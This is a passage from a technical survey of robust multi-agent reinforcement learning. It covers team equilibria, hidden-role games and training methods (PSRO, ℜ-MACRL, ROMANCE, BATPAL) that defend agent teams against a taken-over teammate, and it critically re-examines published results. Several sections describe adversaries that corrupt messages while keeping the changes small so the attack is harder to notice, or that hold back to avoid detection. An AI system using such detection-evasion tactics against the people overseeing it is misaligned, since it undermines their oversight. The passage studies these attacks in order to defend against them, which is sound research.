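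Communication during the game also makes the computation easier. The team then acts like one player with all its members' information, and an algorithm can find the equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. The other two problems are FNP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. TMECor is difficult because there are so many joint plans, so Celli and Gatti start with a short list of plans and add the team's best response in each round, as in the double oracle algorithm. They prove that some optimal mixture uses no more joint plans than the adversary has sequences of moves. This is mildly encouraging for PSRO, because an optimal mixture may need only a small part of the team's policy space.

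The coin game probably overstates how much coordination matters in a typical game. Celli and Gatti generated random three-player games with payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In games with about 2,000 possible outcomes, communicating during play could in theory multiply the value of a common signal by more than 45, but on average it multiplied it by less than 2. Tasks in which one mismatched action ruins the result, such as lifting a heavy food item, may be closer to the coin game than to these random games.

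### Team-PSRO

*Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2023) extends the loop to two opposing teams, each with its own common signal. It runs PSRO with a Nash solver, treating each team as one player. In every round, MAPPO trains a new policy for each member of each team, and a team's new policies join its population as one joint policy.

With exact best responses, the tabular version reaches a TMECor. A second version, Mix-and-Match, also combines members' policies from different rounds. If a team of two has ten joint policies, this gives 100 pairs without more training. The extra pairs can improve the mixture, but if both teams do this, the payoff table grows from 100 entries to 10,000.

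McAleer and colleagues tested exact versions of both methods on four-player Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice. Mix-and-Match needed fewer rounds than the basic method but more computing time, because filling the table took longer than computing best responses in these small games. In Google Research Football, where training takes most of the computing time, they compared both methods with self-play, using the MAPPO algorithm for all three. Both did better than self-play in Elo rating, goal difference against the game's built-in opponent, and a comparison of whole populations, and Mix-and-Match did best.

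The football results measure strength against particular opponents, not the worst-case return. McAleer and colleagues also report that progress in Kuhn poker levelled off indefinitely even with exact best responses, so the guarantee of eventual convergence may have little practical use. According to *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024), applying PSRO directly to joint policies is infeasible for large team games. *Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (2024) tries to make the team's training easier by updating teammates one after another, with a guarantee that the team's reward doesn't fall.

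### What an algorithm can compute without a common signal

In *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*, Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022) study longer games in which a team without explicit communication or coordination faces one adversary. All players see the state, and their actions determine the rewards and the next state. In each round of their algorithm, IPGMax, each team member takes its own policy-gradient step, then the adversary switches to a best response against the whole team. After many rounds, a linear program computes the adversary's final policy.

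The coin game shows why this last step is necessary. If both loyal agents flip fair coins, always choosing 0 is a best response for the hostile agent. But either loyal agent could then raise the team's score from 1/4 to 1/2 by always choosing 1. The three strategies form an equilibrium only if the hostile agent randomises too.

IPGMax finds an approximate Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states, the sum of the players' action counts, $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. The sum matters because three agents with ten actions each have 30 actions in total but 1,000 joint actions. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee the team's best equilibrium, so it doesn't rule out a result like the one in which everyone chooses 0. It also requires the state to be fully visible, which isn't the case in most tasks used in takeover tests.

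### An opponent hidden inside the team

In all these team models, the adversary is a separate player whom the team can identify from the start. A taken-over teammate, by contrast, may hold the team's common signal, and its teammates don't know that it is hostile.

In *Hidden-Role Games*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) address both problems. They study games such as Mafia, in which a minority of players secretly work against the rest, and argue that TMECor doesn't fit these games because a team can't agree on a common signal before its members know who belongs to it. They split each player $i$ into a loyal version $i^+$ and a hostile version $i^-$. Other players see the actions and messages of player $i$ but not which version produced them. The loyal versions choose the strategy with the best worst case, assuming the adversary knows this strategy. Without that assumption, the loyal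 players could identify the hostile ones at once by agreeing on a secret password.

If a trusted mediator is available, each player reports to it privately and receives a recommended action. Hostile players can lie to the mediator and ignore its advice, but they see only their own recommendations. If more than half of the players are loyal and every pair has a private channel, cryptographic protocols can replace the mediator. Carminati and colleagues prove that an algorithm can then compute the game's value in polynomial time if the number of players is fixed and one adversary coordinates the hostile players. They computed exact equilibria for the party game Avalon with five and six players.

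A foraging team of four with one hostile agent has the necessary majority. However, the agents in the earlier specification exchange no messages, so their designers would have to add these channels.

Private recommendations don't always restore the value of a common coin. Consider a version of the coin game in which each of the three agents is equally likely to be hostile, and the team still scores when the two loyal agents match and the hostile one differs. The mediator sends all three agents the same bit with probability $a$. Otherwise, it picks one agent uniformly at random and sends that agent the opposite bit from the other two. Swapping the agents or the bits doesn't change the game, so the team loses nothing by using a plan of this form.

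If the hostile agent follows its recommendation, the team scores only when that agent was the odd one out, which has probability $(1-a)/3$. If it does the opposite, the team scores when all three recommendations agreed, which has probability $a$. The lower of these two probabilities is highest at $a=1/4$, where both equal 1/4. Three separate fair coins do equally well, so in this game the team loses the whole benefit of shared randomness because it doesn't know who is hostile.

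### Keeping the draw secret or doing without it

A designer can limit a leak by giving each agent only the part of the random draw that it needs. This helps most when one agent's instructions reveal little about the others' plans. For example, if agent 1 only needs to know whether to go north or south, it doesn't have to know which of ten joint policies the team drew.

The team can also make a new draw when it suspects a takeover. Suppose the two halves of a game contribute equally to the returns in the first meta-game, and the adversary knows the draw for the first half only. The mixture then earns $(7.33+11.33)/2\approx9.33$, compared with 8 for always playing D2. But the team must keep the new draw from the suspected agent. If it excludes the wrong agent, the taken-over agent learns the new draw while a loyal agent continues with the old policy.

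The team can also use a single joint policy in which each agent changes its behaviour as it gathers evidence about its teammates, like the belief-based policies described earlier. The taken-over agent then has no shared random choice to learn, and each agent can still randomise its own moves. In tasks like the coin game, though, the team loses the advantage of coordinating on a random choice that the taken-over agent can't predict. D3 shows that this loss can be small when one policy handles several attacks.

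To measure how much a team depends on secrecy, a tester can train two adversaries for each position, one that receives the draw and one that doesn't. If the draw may leak, the lower of the two returns is the upper bound on the worst case, even if it comes from the adversary without the draw.

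## A case in detail: corrupted messages and a learned filter

Loyal agents need a common random signal only if they have to switch policies together. If a separate component defends the team, it can make the random choice alone. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) used PSRO to train such a component, a filter for the messages that agents send each other. This is the clearest published use of PSRO against a taken-over teammate. The adversary corrupts the messages of one agent, which otherwise follows its learned policy.

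### Corrupting a message

Each agent in these teams has one policy for its actions and another for its messages, which are lists of numbers. Both policies depend on the agent's history and on the messages it has received. A communication protocol combines the outgoing messages and passes the result to each agent. In a captured agent, both policies keep working, but a third policy alters each message before it is sent.

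If the agent was going to send $m^{out}$, the adversary picks a list of numbers $\delta$ and sends either the sum $m^{out}+\delta$ or a weighted average of the two. A neural network sets the mean of $\delta$ based on the agent's history, the messages it received and $m^{out}$, and the adversary draws $\delta$ from a normal distribution around that mean. It learns with PPO from the negative of the team's reward, without access to the team's network weights. Training maximises

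$$J_{\text{PPO}}(-R)\;-\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(m^{out}-m^{adv})^2\big],$$

where $m^{adv}$ is the altered message. The second term penalises large changes, to make the attack harder to notice.

The attack works by changing a teammate's decision. In an illustration by Xue and colleagues, a loyal agent values three actions at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.76, so it picks the second. A corrupted message raises the value of the third to 0.93, so the agent picks it instead. A filter doesn't have to repair the message exactly, because bringing that value down to 0.85 is enough for the agent to go back to the second action.

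The penalty was weak, with $\alpha = 0.001$, and the changes were not small. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, lists limits of 9 to 12 on the size of $\delta$ for the StarCraft and Predator-Prey tasks. In StarCraft, the means of the original messages could range from −21 to 21. In one StarCraft team that Xue and colleagues examined, the corrupted messages also looked quite different from the originals. An adversary that makes smaller changes may be harder for a filter to detect.

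### Detecting and repairing messages

The filter sits inside the communication protocol and checks messages before the agents receive them. A detector estimates the probability that each message is corrupted and flags messages at random according to these probabilities. A reconstructor replaces each flagged message with an estimate of the original. The agents' policies stay the same.

Both parts learn from simulated games in which the trainer knows which messages the adversary altered and what they originally contained. The filter's training objective has three terms:

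- a PPO term that rewards the detector for a higher team return;
- a term that rewards the detector for labelling messages correctly;
- a penalty for the squared difference between the repaired message and the original.

The second term helps because a detector that learned from the team's return alone could easily get stuck on a poor policy. The reconstructor is also trained on unaltered messages, which it should learn to reproduce, so if the detector flags a loyal agent by mistake, that agent's message should get through almost unchanged.

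Xue and colleagues tested whether the filter needs both its detector and its reconstructor. In one test they replaced the reconstructor with a generator of random messages, and in another they repaired the messages of a randomly chosen agent instead of using the detector. The team of agents recovered poorly in both tests. Xue and colleagues didn't test a filter that deletes flagged messages, which would have been the natural baseline for removing messages, since a random message can itself do harm.

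Detection may also have been easier in the experiments than it would be in practice. The malicious agent was picked at random, but it apparently stayed the same from the training of its adversary to the training of the filter against that adversary. The detector could then learn to recognise that one agent's usual messages instead of learning what corruption looks like. This would be especially easy in a team whose members have different roles.

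Any such filter has to be a trusted component that sees every message. In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues propose that the agents themselves reduce the influence of suspect messages.

### Attack, repair and a second attack

The experiments covered three communication methods. CommNet averages the messages from the previous step, TarMAC lets each agent give more weight to the messages that matter to it, and NDQ teaches agents to send as little as possible. Each result comes from five random seeds and has a 95% confidence interval.

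CommNet controlled three predators hunting six prey on a seven-by-seven grid. Each predator saw only the squares around it. Catching a prey earned a reward of 10 and required at least two predators to strike at the same time. The task had two versions, one with no penalty for a failed strike and one with a penalty of 0.5.

At the start of the adversary's training, when its changes were still close to random noise, the team's return hardly fell. As the adversary learned, the return fell by 40% without a penalty and by 33% with one. In the StarCraft experiment of Lin and colleagues, by contrast, a Stalker acting at random did most of the damage. The comparison is loose, though, because a noisy message may still carry much of its original content.

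The drops of 40% and 33% also aren't worst cases, because Xue and colleagues stopped training the adversary when the return reached preset levels of 23 and 20. They then froze the adversary and trained the filter against it, and the return rose back towards its clean value in both tasks.

For TarMAC, the task was Traffic Junction, with one junction on the easy map and four on the hard one.

| | Easy junction | Hard junctions |
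|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 94.9 ± 0.2% |
| Attack | 87.2 ± 4.68% | 88.75 ± 7.29% |
| Attack with filter | 96.41 ± 1.38% | 93.23 ± 8.11% |

The success rate clearly recovered at the easy junction. On the hard map, the intervals are wider than the changes, so the results aren't reliable evidence that either the attack or the filter had an effect.

NDQ agents played two StarCraft battles that depend on communication. In the first, three Banelings, which explode on contact, have to hit an enemy together before a medical unit can heal it. In the second, only an Overseer knows where the enemies are, and it has to tell two Roaches. The attack sharply reduced the win rate in both battles, and the filter brought it back to about 60% in the first and 55% in the second.

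Xue and colleagues then froze the CommNet filter, which had learned to stop one adversary, and retrained the adversary against it. The return fell again, by about 30% and 20%. The same happened with NDQ.

### Two populations

In response, Xue and colleagues proposed ℜ-MACRL, which runs the PSRO loop with a population of message adversaries and a population of filters, so the final defender is a mixture of filters. The captured agent could infer which filter is in use only from the messages that reach it.

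The two sides don't train on exactly the same game as the meta-game. The meta-game counts only the team's return, but the adversary's training also penalises large changes to messages, and the filter's training rewards correct labels and accurate repairs. The penalty could therefore steer the adversary away from an attack that lowers the return further but changes the message more. With such a small $\alpha$, this may not matter much in practice, but the new policies are not exact best responses.

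The next table compares the ℜ-MACRL defender with a single filter trained in the ordinary way. The numbers, which Xue and colleagues call expected utilities, are the team's average total return, so higher is better. Two of the tasks appear only with two adversaries because they use a larger team.

| Task | One adversary: ℜ-MACRL | One adversary: single filter | Two adversaries: ℜ-MACRL | Two adversaries: single filter |
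|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet, no penalty | 41.75 ± 0.00 | 40.74 ± 0.23 | 41.64 ± 1.90 | 41.25 ± 1.21 |
| CommNet, penalty | 35.38 ± 1.28 | 31.91 ± 0.94 | 36.83 ± 1.71 | 35.27 ± 0.66 |
| TarMAC, easy | −4.08 ± 0.04 | −4.24 ± 0.08 | −0.70 ± 0.00 | −0.80 ± 0.00 |
| TarMAC, hard | −9.33 ± 0.29 | −9.80 ± 0.08 | −0.90 ± 0.00 | −1.00 ± 0.00 |
| NDQ, three Banelings | 12.36 ± 0.26 | 11.32 ± 0.15 | 12.14 ± 0.35 | 11.46 ± 0.23 |
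| NDQ, Overseer and two Roaches | 17.70 ± 0.16 | 16.33 ± 0.54 | 17.72 ± 0.84 | 16.77 ± 0.62 |
| NDQ, four Banelings | – | – | 15.86 ± 0.08 | 15.50 ± 0.29 |
| NDQ, Overseer and three Roaches | – | – | 18.39 ± 0.80 | 17.03 ± 0.53 |

ℜ-MACRL is ahead in all 14 comparisons, though mostly by small margins. With one adversary, the gains range from 2.5% to 10.9%, and none of the intervals overlap. With two adversaries, which can't communicate with each other, the intervals overlap in four of the eight tasks.

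### Which adversaries the numbers refer to

The published version doesn't say which adversaries these averages include. The 2021 version defines a very similar measure in its appendix. If $p(A_i)$ is the probability that the meta-strategy gives to adversary $A_i$, and $\bar R(D,A_i)$ is the average return of defender $D$ against it over 16 games, the utility is

$$u=\sum_i p(A_i)\,\bar R(D,A_i).$$

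The sum covers the adversaries from ℜ-MACRL's own training. For the single filter, Xue and colleagues write that there is only one adversary to compare with. If the published table follows the same definition, the defenders in its two columns faced different opponents. ℜ-MACRL could then score higher because its adversaries were weaker on average, even if its defender was no better.

The CommNet results support this reading. A return of 23 after a 40% fall implies a clean return of about 38, and a return of 20 after a 33% fall implies about 30. From those baselines, the single filter should have earned roughly 27 and 24 after the second attack. The table lists 40.74 and 31.91, so these numbers almost certainly don't come from games against the retrained adversary.

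They are even higher than the estimated clean returns, which is surprising for a team under attack, but possible. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, found that some teams did better with corrupted messages than without, and suggested that those teams were not fully trained. Still, an attack that leaves a team earning more than its clean return is hardly the worst case for that team.

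The results for two adversaries raise the same doubt. In all six tasks with both results, the single filter had a higher return against two adversaries than against one. A true worst-case return can't rise when the adversary captures a second agent. In Traffic Junction, the difference is so large (−1.00 against two adversaries and −9.80 against one on the hard map) that the two sets of results probably use different scales.

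Xue and colleagues do not report freezing the final mixture of filters and training a new adversary against it, the test that had revealed the single filter's weakness. The loop trains an adversary against each intermediate mixture, and if it ran until convergence, it would have found no better adversary. But it also stops after a maximum number of rounds, and the paper gives neither the number of rounds nor the final exploitability.

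The experiments show that learned message attacks can do substantial damage and that an adaptive adversary can get past a single filter. They suggest that a mixture of filters copes at least slightly better with the adversaries seen in training. PSRO was used to reduce losses to new adversaries, but it is still unknown whether the mixture would lose less than 30% and 20% to one.

### Similar loops with an opponent outside the team

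Two more recent projects use PSRO for attack and defence, but neither has a taken-over teammate. *PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) builds on FlipIt, a security game in which an attacker and a defender compete for resources such as servers or passwords. Either player can accept a penalty to seize a resource, and the other doesn't find out until it checks or tries to seize the resource itself. This resembles a hidden takeover, but a captured server has no policy that the attacker could turn against its former owner, and the defender has no teammates.

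PoolFlip is still a useful comparison because Cadet and colleagues tested their defenders against opponents not used in training. Against these opponents, their PSRO defender earned an average reward of 32, while a defender trained with iterated best response, in which each side responds only to the other's latest policy, earned 14. Against the opponents used in training, the difference was smaller, 31 to 23. Keeping old policies therefore seems to have helped most against unfamiliar behaviour. However, the unfamiliar opponents followed fixed rules, and an adversary trained to exploit the PSRO defender might do much more damage.

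Cadet and colleagues also list earlier security work that uses PSRO and related methods. In one of these projects, Guo and colleagues train joint policies to withstand adversarial attacks. Cadet and colleagues describe the project in one line and don't say whether the attacker controls a team member.

*UC-PSRO* (Jiang, 2026) simulates a swarm of 25 drones that has to reach a target guarded by air defences and interceptors. The opponent is a separate side that can jam the links between drones but can't take over a drone or forge its messages. The method combines PSRO with randomly cutting communication links during training and changing the relative importance of goals such as speed and survival from game to game.

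Unlike the ℜ-MACRL experiments, this study froze each finished team and trained a new opponent against it. The new opponent averaged 0.24 ± 0.31 against the PSRO team and −0.39 ± 1.08 against a team trained only with a scripted opponent. A lower score means a less exploitable team, so PSRO showed no advantage. The difference is well within the variation between games. Jiang notes that 80 training updates may have been too few for the new opponent to find either team's weaknesses.

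The PSRO team also completed its mission in at most 1% of games, compared with 23% to 35% for the team trained with the scripted opponent. PSRO may not be the cause, since a team trained with changing goals but without PSRO did nearly as badly.

In an earlier round of experiments, PSRO appeared to make the team about ten times less exploitable. However, both that team and the one it was compared with had learned to stay away from the target. The advantage disappeared once Jiang changed the reward so that they attempted the mission. A low exploitability score is therefore hard to interpret without the team's clean return.

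## Other ways to build a varied set of adversaries

In PSRO, a new adversary differs from earlier ones only because the team mixture it trains against has changed. Some other methods leave out the meta-game and train one team against a group of adversaries, so they need another way to stop those adversaries from all learning the same attack.

The simplest way is to rely on chance. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) present RAP, a method that trains several adversaries alongside a robot and picks one uniformly at random for each game. The adversaries all have the same goal and differ only in their random starting weights and the noise in their training. If a robot learning to walk east faces a single adversary that settles on a north wind, it learns to push against that wind and may fall over in any other. In simulation, robots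 trained with one adversary did well against it but badly against adversaries from other training runs, while robots trained with three coped with both their own adversaries and those from other runs. In tests with unfamiliar friction, a hopping robot scored 472 on average after ordinary training, 913 after training with one adversary and 1,598 after training with three. More than three didn't help, perhaps because the adversaries had to share a fixed number of training steps. Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theory of why extra adversaries help. Their adversaries also aren't teammates, since they only add small disturbances to a single robot's actions.

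### ROMANCE: different victims at different moments

ROMANCE, a 2023 method used as a baseline in the Wolfpack comparison, applies the idea to teams and rewards the attackers for differing from one another. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*. They let an attacker alter only a fixed number of actions per game, between four and eight depending on the map, because an unlimited attacker could destroy the team.

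The attacker has a limited number of strikes, and at each step it either strikes one agent or does nothing. A struck agent must take the action with the lowest value according to its own network, so the attacker learns only which agent to strike and when. Against a fixed team, this is a single-agent problem in which the state includes the number of strikes left and the reward is the negative of the team's reward. Attackers tend to use up their strikes early, so training also penalises them for striking much more often than a reference policy that rarely strikes.

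ROMANCE keeps an archive of attackers and repeats four steps.

1. **Select.** It draws a few attackers from the archive and favours those that do the most damage, which it measures by the negative of the team's discounted return.
2. **Train the attackers.** Each one learns to lower the team's return, and the group earns a bonus for making different choices.
3. **Update the archive.** It compares each newly trained attacker with the most similar one in the archive. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the new attacker joins the archive. Otherwise, one of the two stays, chosen at random. When the archive is full, the oldest attacker leaves.
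4. **Train the team.** The attackers stay fixed while the team learns to win against them, using QMIX.

The archive keeps old attacks available, so that the team doesn't forget how to handle them. The bonus uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $v_j$ gives attacker $j$'s probability of each choice in a state and $\bar v$ is the average over all $n$ attackers, the divergence is

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(v_j\,\|\,\bar v),$$

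where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Wolfpack attack. Suppose two attackers choose between striking agent 1, striking agent 2 and waiting, with probabilities $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.8, 0.1)$. Their average is $(0.45, 0.45, 0.1)$ and the divergence is about 0.31. If both had the same probabilities, it would be 0. ROMANCE averages this over the states in which the attackers strike.

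Yuan and colleagues tested the method on six StarCraft maps with five runs each. This table shows the percentage of games won, averaged over the six maps.

| Training method | No attack | Random attack | New ROMANCE attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 95 | 75 | 32 |
| Random disruptions | 96 | 76 | 53 |
| RARL (one adversary) | 87 | 69 | 58 |
| RAP | 94 | 80 | 70 |
| ROMANCE | 96 | 83 | 83 |

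Against the new attackers, ROMANCE's advantage over RAP was statistically significant on four of the six maps. The comparison favours ROMANCE, though, because the new attackers came from extra runs of ROMANCE. The advantage also held when the attackers got more strikes than in training. In a five-against-five battle, teams trained against eight strikes per game faced 14, and ROMANCE won 41.5% of games, compared with 14.0% for RAP and 2.8% for ordinary QMIX.

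Random starts produced little variety here, although Vinitsky and colleagues had found them sufficient. Without the bonus and the archive, most attackers in a population clustered around a few behaviours. In one battle, the team also won less often when Yuan and colleagues removed the bonus or made it very small.

### BATPAL: adversaries sorted by severity

A taken-over teammate can alter every action it takes in a game, but it may not be trying to minimize the team's return. It could be faulty, or it could hold back to avoid detection. In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) train a team for adversaries with unknown goals. The other agents can't see the adversary's reward, so the paper's method, BATPAL, sorts adversaries by the harm they do to a cooperative reference team trained without an adversary.

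Let $V_{\max}$ be the reference team's clean return and $V_{\min}$ the lowest return that an adversary can force on it by controlling a given agent. If the reference team earns $V$ with a particular adversary, that adversary's severity is

$$\eta=\frac{V_{\max}-V}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}.$$

Severity is 0 for an adversary that does no harm and 1 for the most harmful one. BATPAL divides this range into $K$ equal bands. With $V_{\max}=20$, $V_{\min}=4$ and $K=4$, each band covers 4 points of return.

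| Band | Severity | Reference team's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0, up to 0.25 | 16 to just under 20 |
| 2 | above 0.25, up to 0.5 | 12 to just under 16 |
| 3 | above 0.5, up to 0.75 | 8 to just under 12 |
| 4 | above 0.75, up to 1 | 4 to just under 8 |

An adversary that leaves the reference team with 9 has a severity of $11/16$, or about 0.69, and belongs to band 3.

Every band contains some adversary, at least when the agents see the full state. To prove this, Kazari and Dán mix the most harmful policy with the loyal one. As the harmful policy's share rises from 0 to 1, the reference team's return falls continuously from 20 to 4, so it passes through every band.

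The bands force some variety because two policies that leave the same team with different returns must behave differently. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the two returns are $V_1$ and $V_2$, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies is at least

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{2}(V_1-V_2)^2.$$

This bound is weak in practice. With $\gamma=0.99$, a difference of 20 in the returns guarantees a divergence of only 0.02. Adversaries in neighbouring bands may be almost identical, for example if the reference team's return is 12 with one and 11.9 with the other, so with only two bands the theory guarantees no variety.

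### One adversary in two environments

For each band, BATPAL trains the adversary that does the most harm to the team currently in training. The band, however, depends on the reference team. The same policy therefore has to play in two environments, one with the current team and one with the reference team. Let $J_{\text{now}}$ and $J_{\text{ref}}$ be the returns of these two teams with adversary $\rho$. In band 3 of the example, the adversary's problem is

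$$\min_\rho\ J_{\text{now}}(\rho)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 8\le J_{\text{ref}}(\rho)\le 12.$$

Zhu and colleagues' attack on safety costs also had a constraint, but it used a single set of games for both the goal and the constraint, while BATPAL needs two sets.

To handle the constraint, Kazari and Dán use the log-barrier method, which replaces it with penalties that grow without limit near the edges of the band. For a band from $l$ to $h$, the adversary minimises

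$$J_{\text{now}}-\lambda\log(J_{\text{ref}}-l)-\lambda\log(h-J_{\text{ref}}).$$

Suppose $\lambda=0.1$. In the middle of band 3, at a reference return of 10, the slopes of the two penalties cancel. At 8.5, a small increase in the reference return lowers the objective at a rate of 0.17 per point, and at 8.1 the rate is 0.97. Near the edge, the adversary therefore gains little from lowering the current team's return if this also lowers the reference team's return by the same amount.

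Kazari and Dán prove that if the starting policy is inside the band, gradient steps of a suitable size bring the adversary close to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help. The proof doesn't rule out a better attack elsewhere in the band, and the required step sizes take a lot of computation to find. Estimates of the reference return are also noisy, so an update can easily push a policy near an edge out of the band. The practical version therefore uses PPO's limited updates. If a policy leaves its band, training stops optimizing it to hurt the current team and moves it back towards the middle of the band.

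### Teaching the team to infer the band

The loyal agents don't observe which agent is hostile or how severe the attack is. With five agents and four severity bands, there are 21 possibilities, including no takeover. As in EIR-MAPPO, a belief network estimates the probability of each and passes the estimates to each loyal agent's policy. The team learns to maximise its average return under this belief, assuming the worst adversary within each band.

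In theory, the adversaries should learn at least as fast as the team, but the experiments used the same learning rate for both sides and updated at most one of the $K$ adversaries for each update of the team. Each adversary therefore learned more slowly than the team, so some training attacks may have been weaker than the best ones in their bands.

Kazari and Dán judge a team by its Bayesian regret. Against one adversary, regret is the return of the best possible reply minus the team's own return. If the best reply earns 15 and the team earns 13, its regret is 2. Bayesian regret averages this over the possible victims and adversaries:

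$$\mathcal R(\pi)=\mathbb E_{(v,\rho)}\Big[\max_{\pi'}J(\pi'_{-v},\rho)-J(\pi_{-v},\rho)\Big].$$

They also prove a bound. Take the policy with the best worst-case return against band $k$ for a known victim. Against any adversary in that band, its regret is at most

$$\frac{k\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min})}{K}.$$

In the example, the regret bounds for bands 1 to 4 are 4, 8, 12 and 16. In band 2, the best reply to any adversary earns at most 20, because no team can earn more than that with any teammate. The reference team earns at least 12 against every adversary in the band, so the best policy for the band also guarantees at least 12, and its regret is at most $20-12=8$. With a single band, the bound would be 16 for every adversary, however mild.

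The bound is weak evidence that BATPAL's training helps, because the reference team satisfies it too. If an adversary leaves the reference team with 14, that team's regret is at most 6, which is below the bound of 8 for band 2. The bound also assumes full visibility and applies to a policy built for one known victim and band, so it doesn't cover the team that BATPAL trains, which has to infer both.

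### How well BATPAL does

The main experiments used four tasks: Level-Based Foraging with five agents, the movement task Spread with three agents, and two StarCraft battles, 2s3z with five units and MMM with ten. All teams trained with four bands and MAPPO. The baselines were ordinary MAPPO, RAP adapted to teams, EIR-MAPPO, and Gen-Maxmin, whose adversary attacks in half its steps on average and cooperates in the rest.

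Kazari and Dán tested every team against ten adversaries. Four came from BATPAL's training and one each from RAP's, EIR-MAPPO's and Gen-Maxmin's. No team had trained against the other three. Of these, ACT minimises the team's reward, while DYN-1 and DYN-2 also try to behave normally. The table gives each method's lowest score against the ten. The StarCraft scores are shares of games won, and the others are rewards rescaled from 0 to 1.

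| Method | Foraging | Spread | 2s3z | MMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| RAP | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Gen-Maxmin | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| EIR-MAPPO | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| BATPAL | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

BATPAL had the highest minimum score in all four tasks, and its clean scores were at least as high as MAPPO's. In 2s3z, it won 72% of its games against ACT, while no baseline won more than 35%. A team that knew the adversary's type and had trained against it won 75%.

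The results against the baselines' own adversaries are more mixed. In Kazari and Dán's figures, BATPAL beat the robust baselines in only seven of 12 comparisons, although they write that it almost always did. Against Gen-Maxmin's own adversary in foraging, for example, Gen-Maxmin scored 0.68 and BATPAL scored 0.38. In another StarCraft battle, in which the team had 11 marines, BATPAL won only 29% of games against the adversary from EIR-MAPPO's training. EIR-MAPPO and RAP each won at least 39% against every one of the seven adversaries tested.

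The severity bands measure harm to the reference team, so they also don't rank attacks by the damage they do to the finished team. In 2s3z, BATPAL won 55% of its games against its band 2 adversary and 70% against its band 4 adversary. An attack that the reference team handles fairly well may be harder for a team with different habits.

Changes to the method give some idea of which parts matter. These are the shares of 2s3z games won.

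| Version | ACT | DYN-1 | Gen-Maxmin's adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BATPAL | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| No belief | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| True type instead of belief | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| No PPO limits on adversary updates | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Four fixed adversaries | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

It seems odd that agents do worse with the true type than with an estimate of it. Kazari and Dán explain that the type gives the severity of an attack but not what the adversary is doing. Another possible reason is that removing the belief network also removes the agents' memory, as in the EIR-MAPPO comparison.

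The four fixed adversaries made different trade-offs between damage and detection, so this version also trained against varied behaviour. Its poor results could mean that severity bands produce a more useful kind of variety. But BATPAL's adversaries also kept learning, while these four stayed fixed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

More bands helped in some tasks. In 2s3z, BATPAL won 16% of its games against ACT with three bands, 72% with four and 79% with five. In MMM, the number of bands made almost no difference. BATPAL took 10% to 19% longer to train than EIR-MAPPO for the same number of game steps.

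The method can also treat several hostile agents as one adversary. In MMM, a team trained for three victims won 32% of its games when ACT controlled two agents, while RAP's team won 24%. With three hostile agents, neither team won any games.

### Three methods side by side

| | PSRO | ROMANCE | BATPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes adversaries differ | Each trains against a new mixture of teams | A bonus for choosing different victims and moments, and an archive that limits near-copies | Each has to keep the reference team's return in its own band |
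| How the team weights them | By the meta-strategy, which the solver updates every round | By drawing attackers from the archive, with a preference for damaging ones | By fixed probabilities in training and by its belief during a game |
| What theory guarantees | A Nash equilibrium, given finitely many policies, exact payoffs and exact best responses | No bound on the worst-case return | A regret bound for a policy built for one known victim and band |
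| What training costs | New best responses every round and a growing table of games | Repeated training of several attackers and one team | A reference team, $K$ adversaries and two sets of games |

None of the published experiments described here compares all three methods on a taken-over teammate, so the table doesn't show which works best. ROMANCE and BATPAL each produce one team policy, so the agents don't need to share a secret draw as they do with PSRO.

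### When the worst-case mixture is too cautious

An equilibrium solver may give no weight to an adversary that is common but not the most harmful. In this invented table, the hostile teammate is either a saboteur or merely slow.

| | Saboteur | Slow teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious team | 6 | 9 |
| Trusting team | 5 | 17 |

The saboteur does more damage to both teams, so the equilibrium adversary always uses it and the team always plays cautiously. Playing cautiously guarantees a return of 6 instead of 5 but gives up 8 points with a slow teammate. If every teammate is either a saboteur or slow, the cautious policy has the higher average return only when more than eight in nine are saboteurs.

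The guarantee of 6 matters most if an attacker can choose how the teammate behaves, but an average over likely behaviours is more useful if takeovers come mostly from faults. The cautious team has a regret of 0 with the saboteur and 8 with the slow teammate, while the trusting team has regrets of 1 and 0. A team may do well with both teammates if it can tell the saboteur from the slow one early enough, which BATPAL's belief network is meant to help it do.

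### When a varied set misses the worst case

A varied set of adversaries helps only if it covers the damaging behaviour. ROMANCE's attackers differ in which agents they attack and when, but they always force the action with the lowest estimated value. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, this left ROMANCE's teams much weaker against Wolfpack than against ROMANCE's own attackers.

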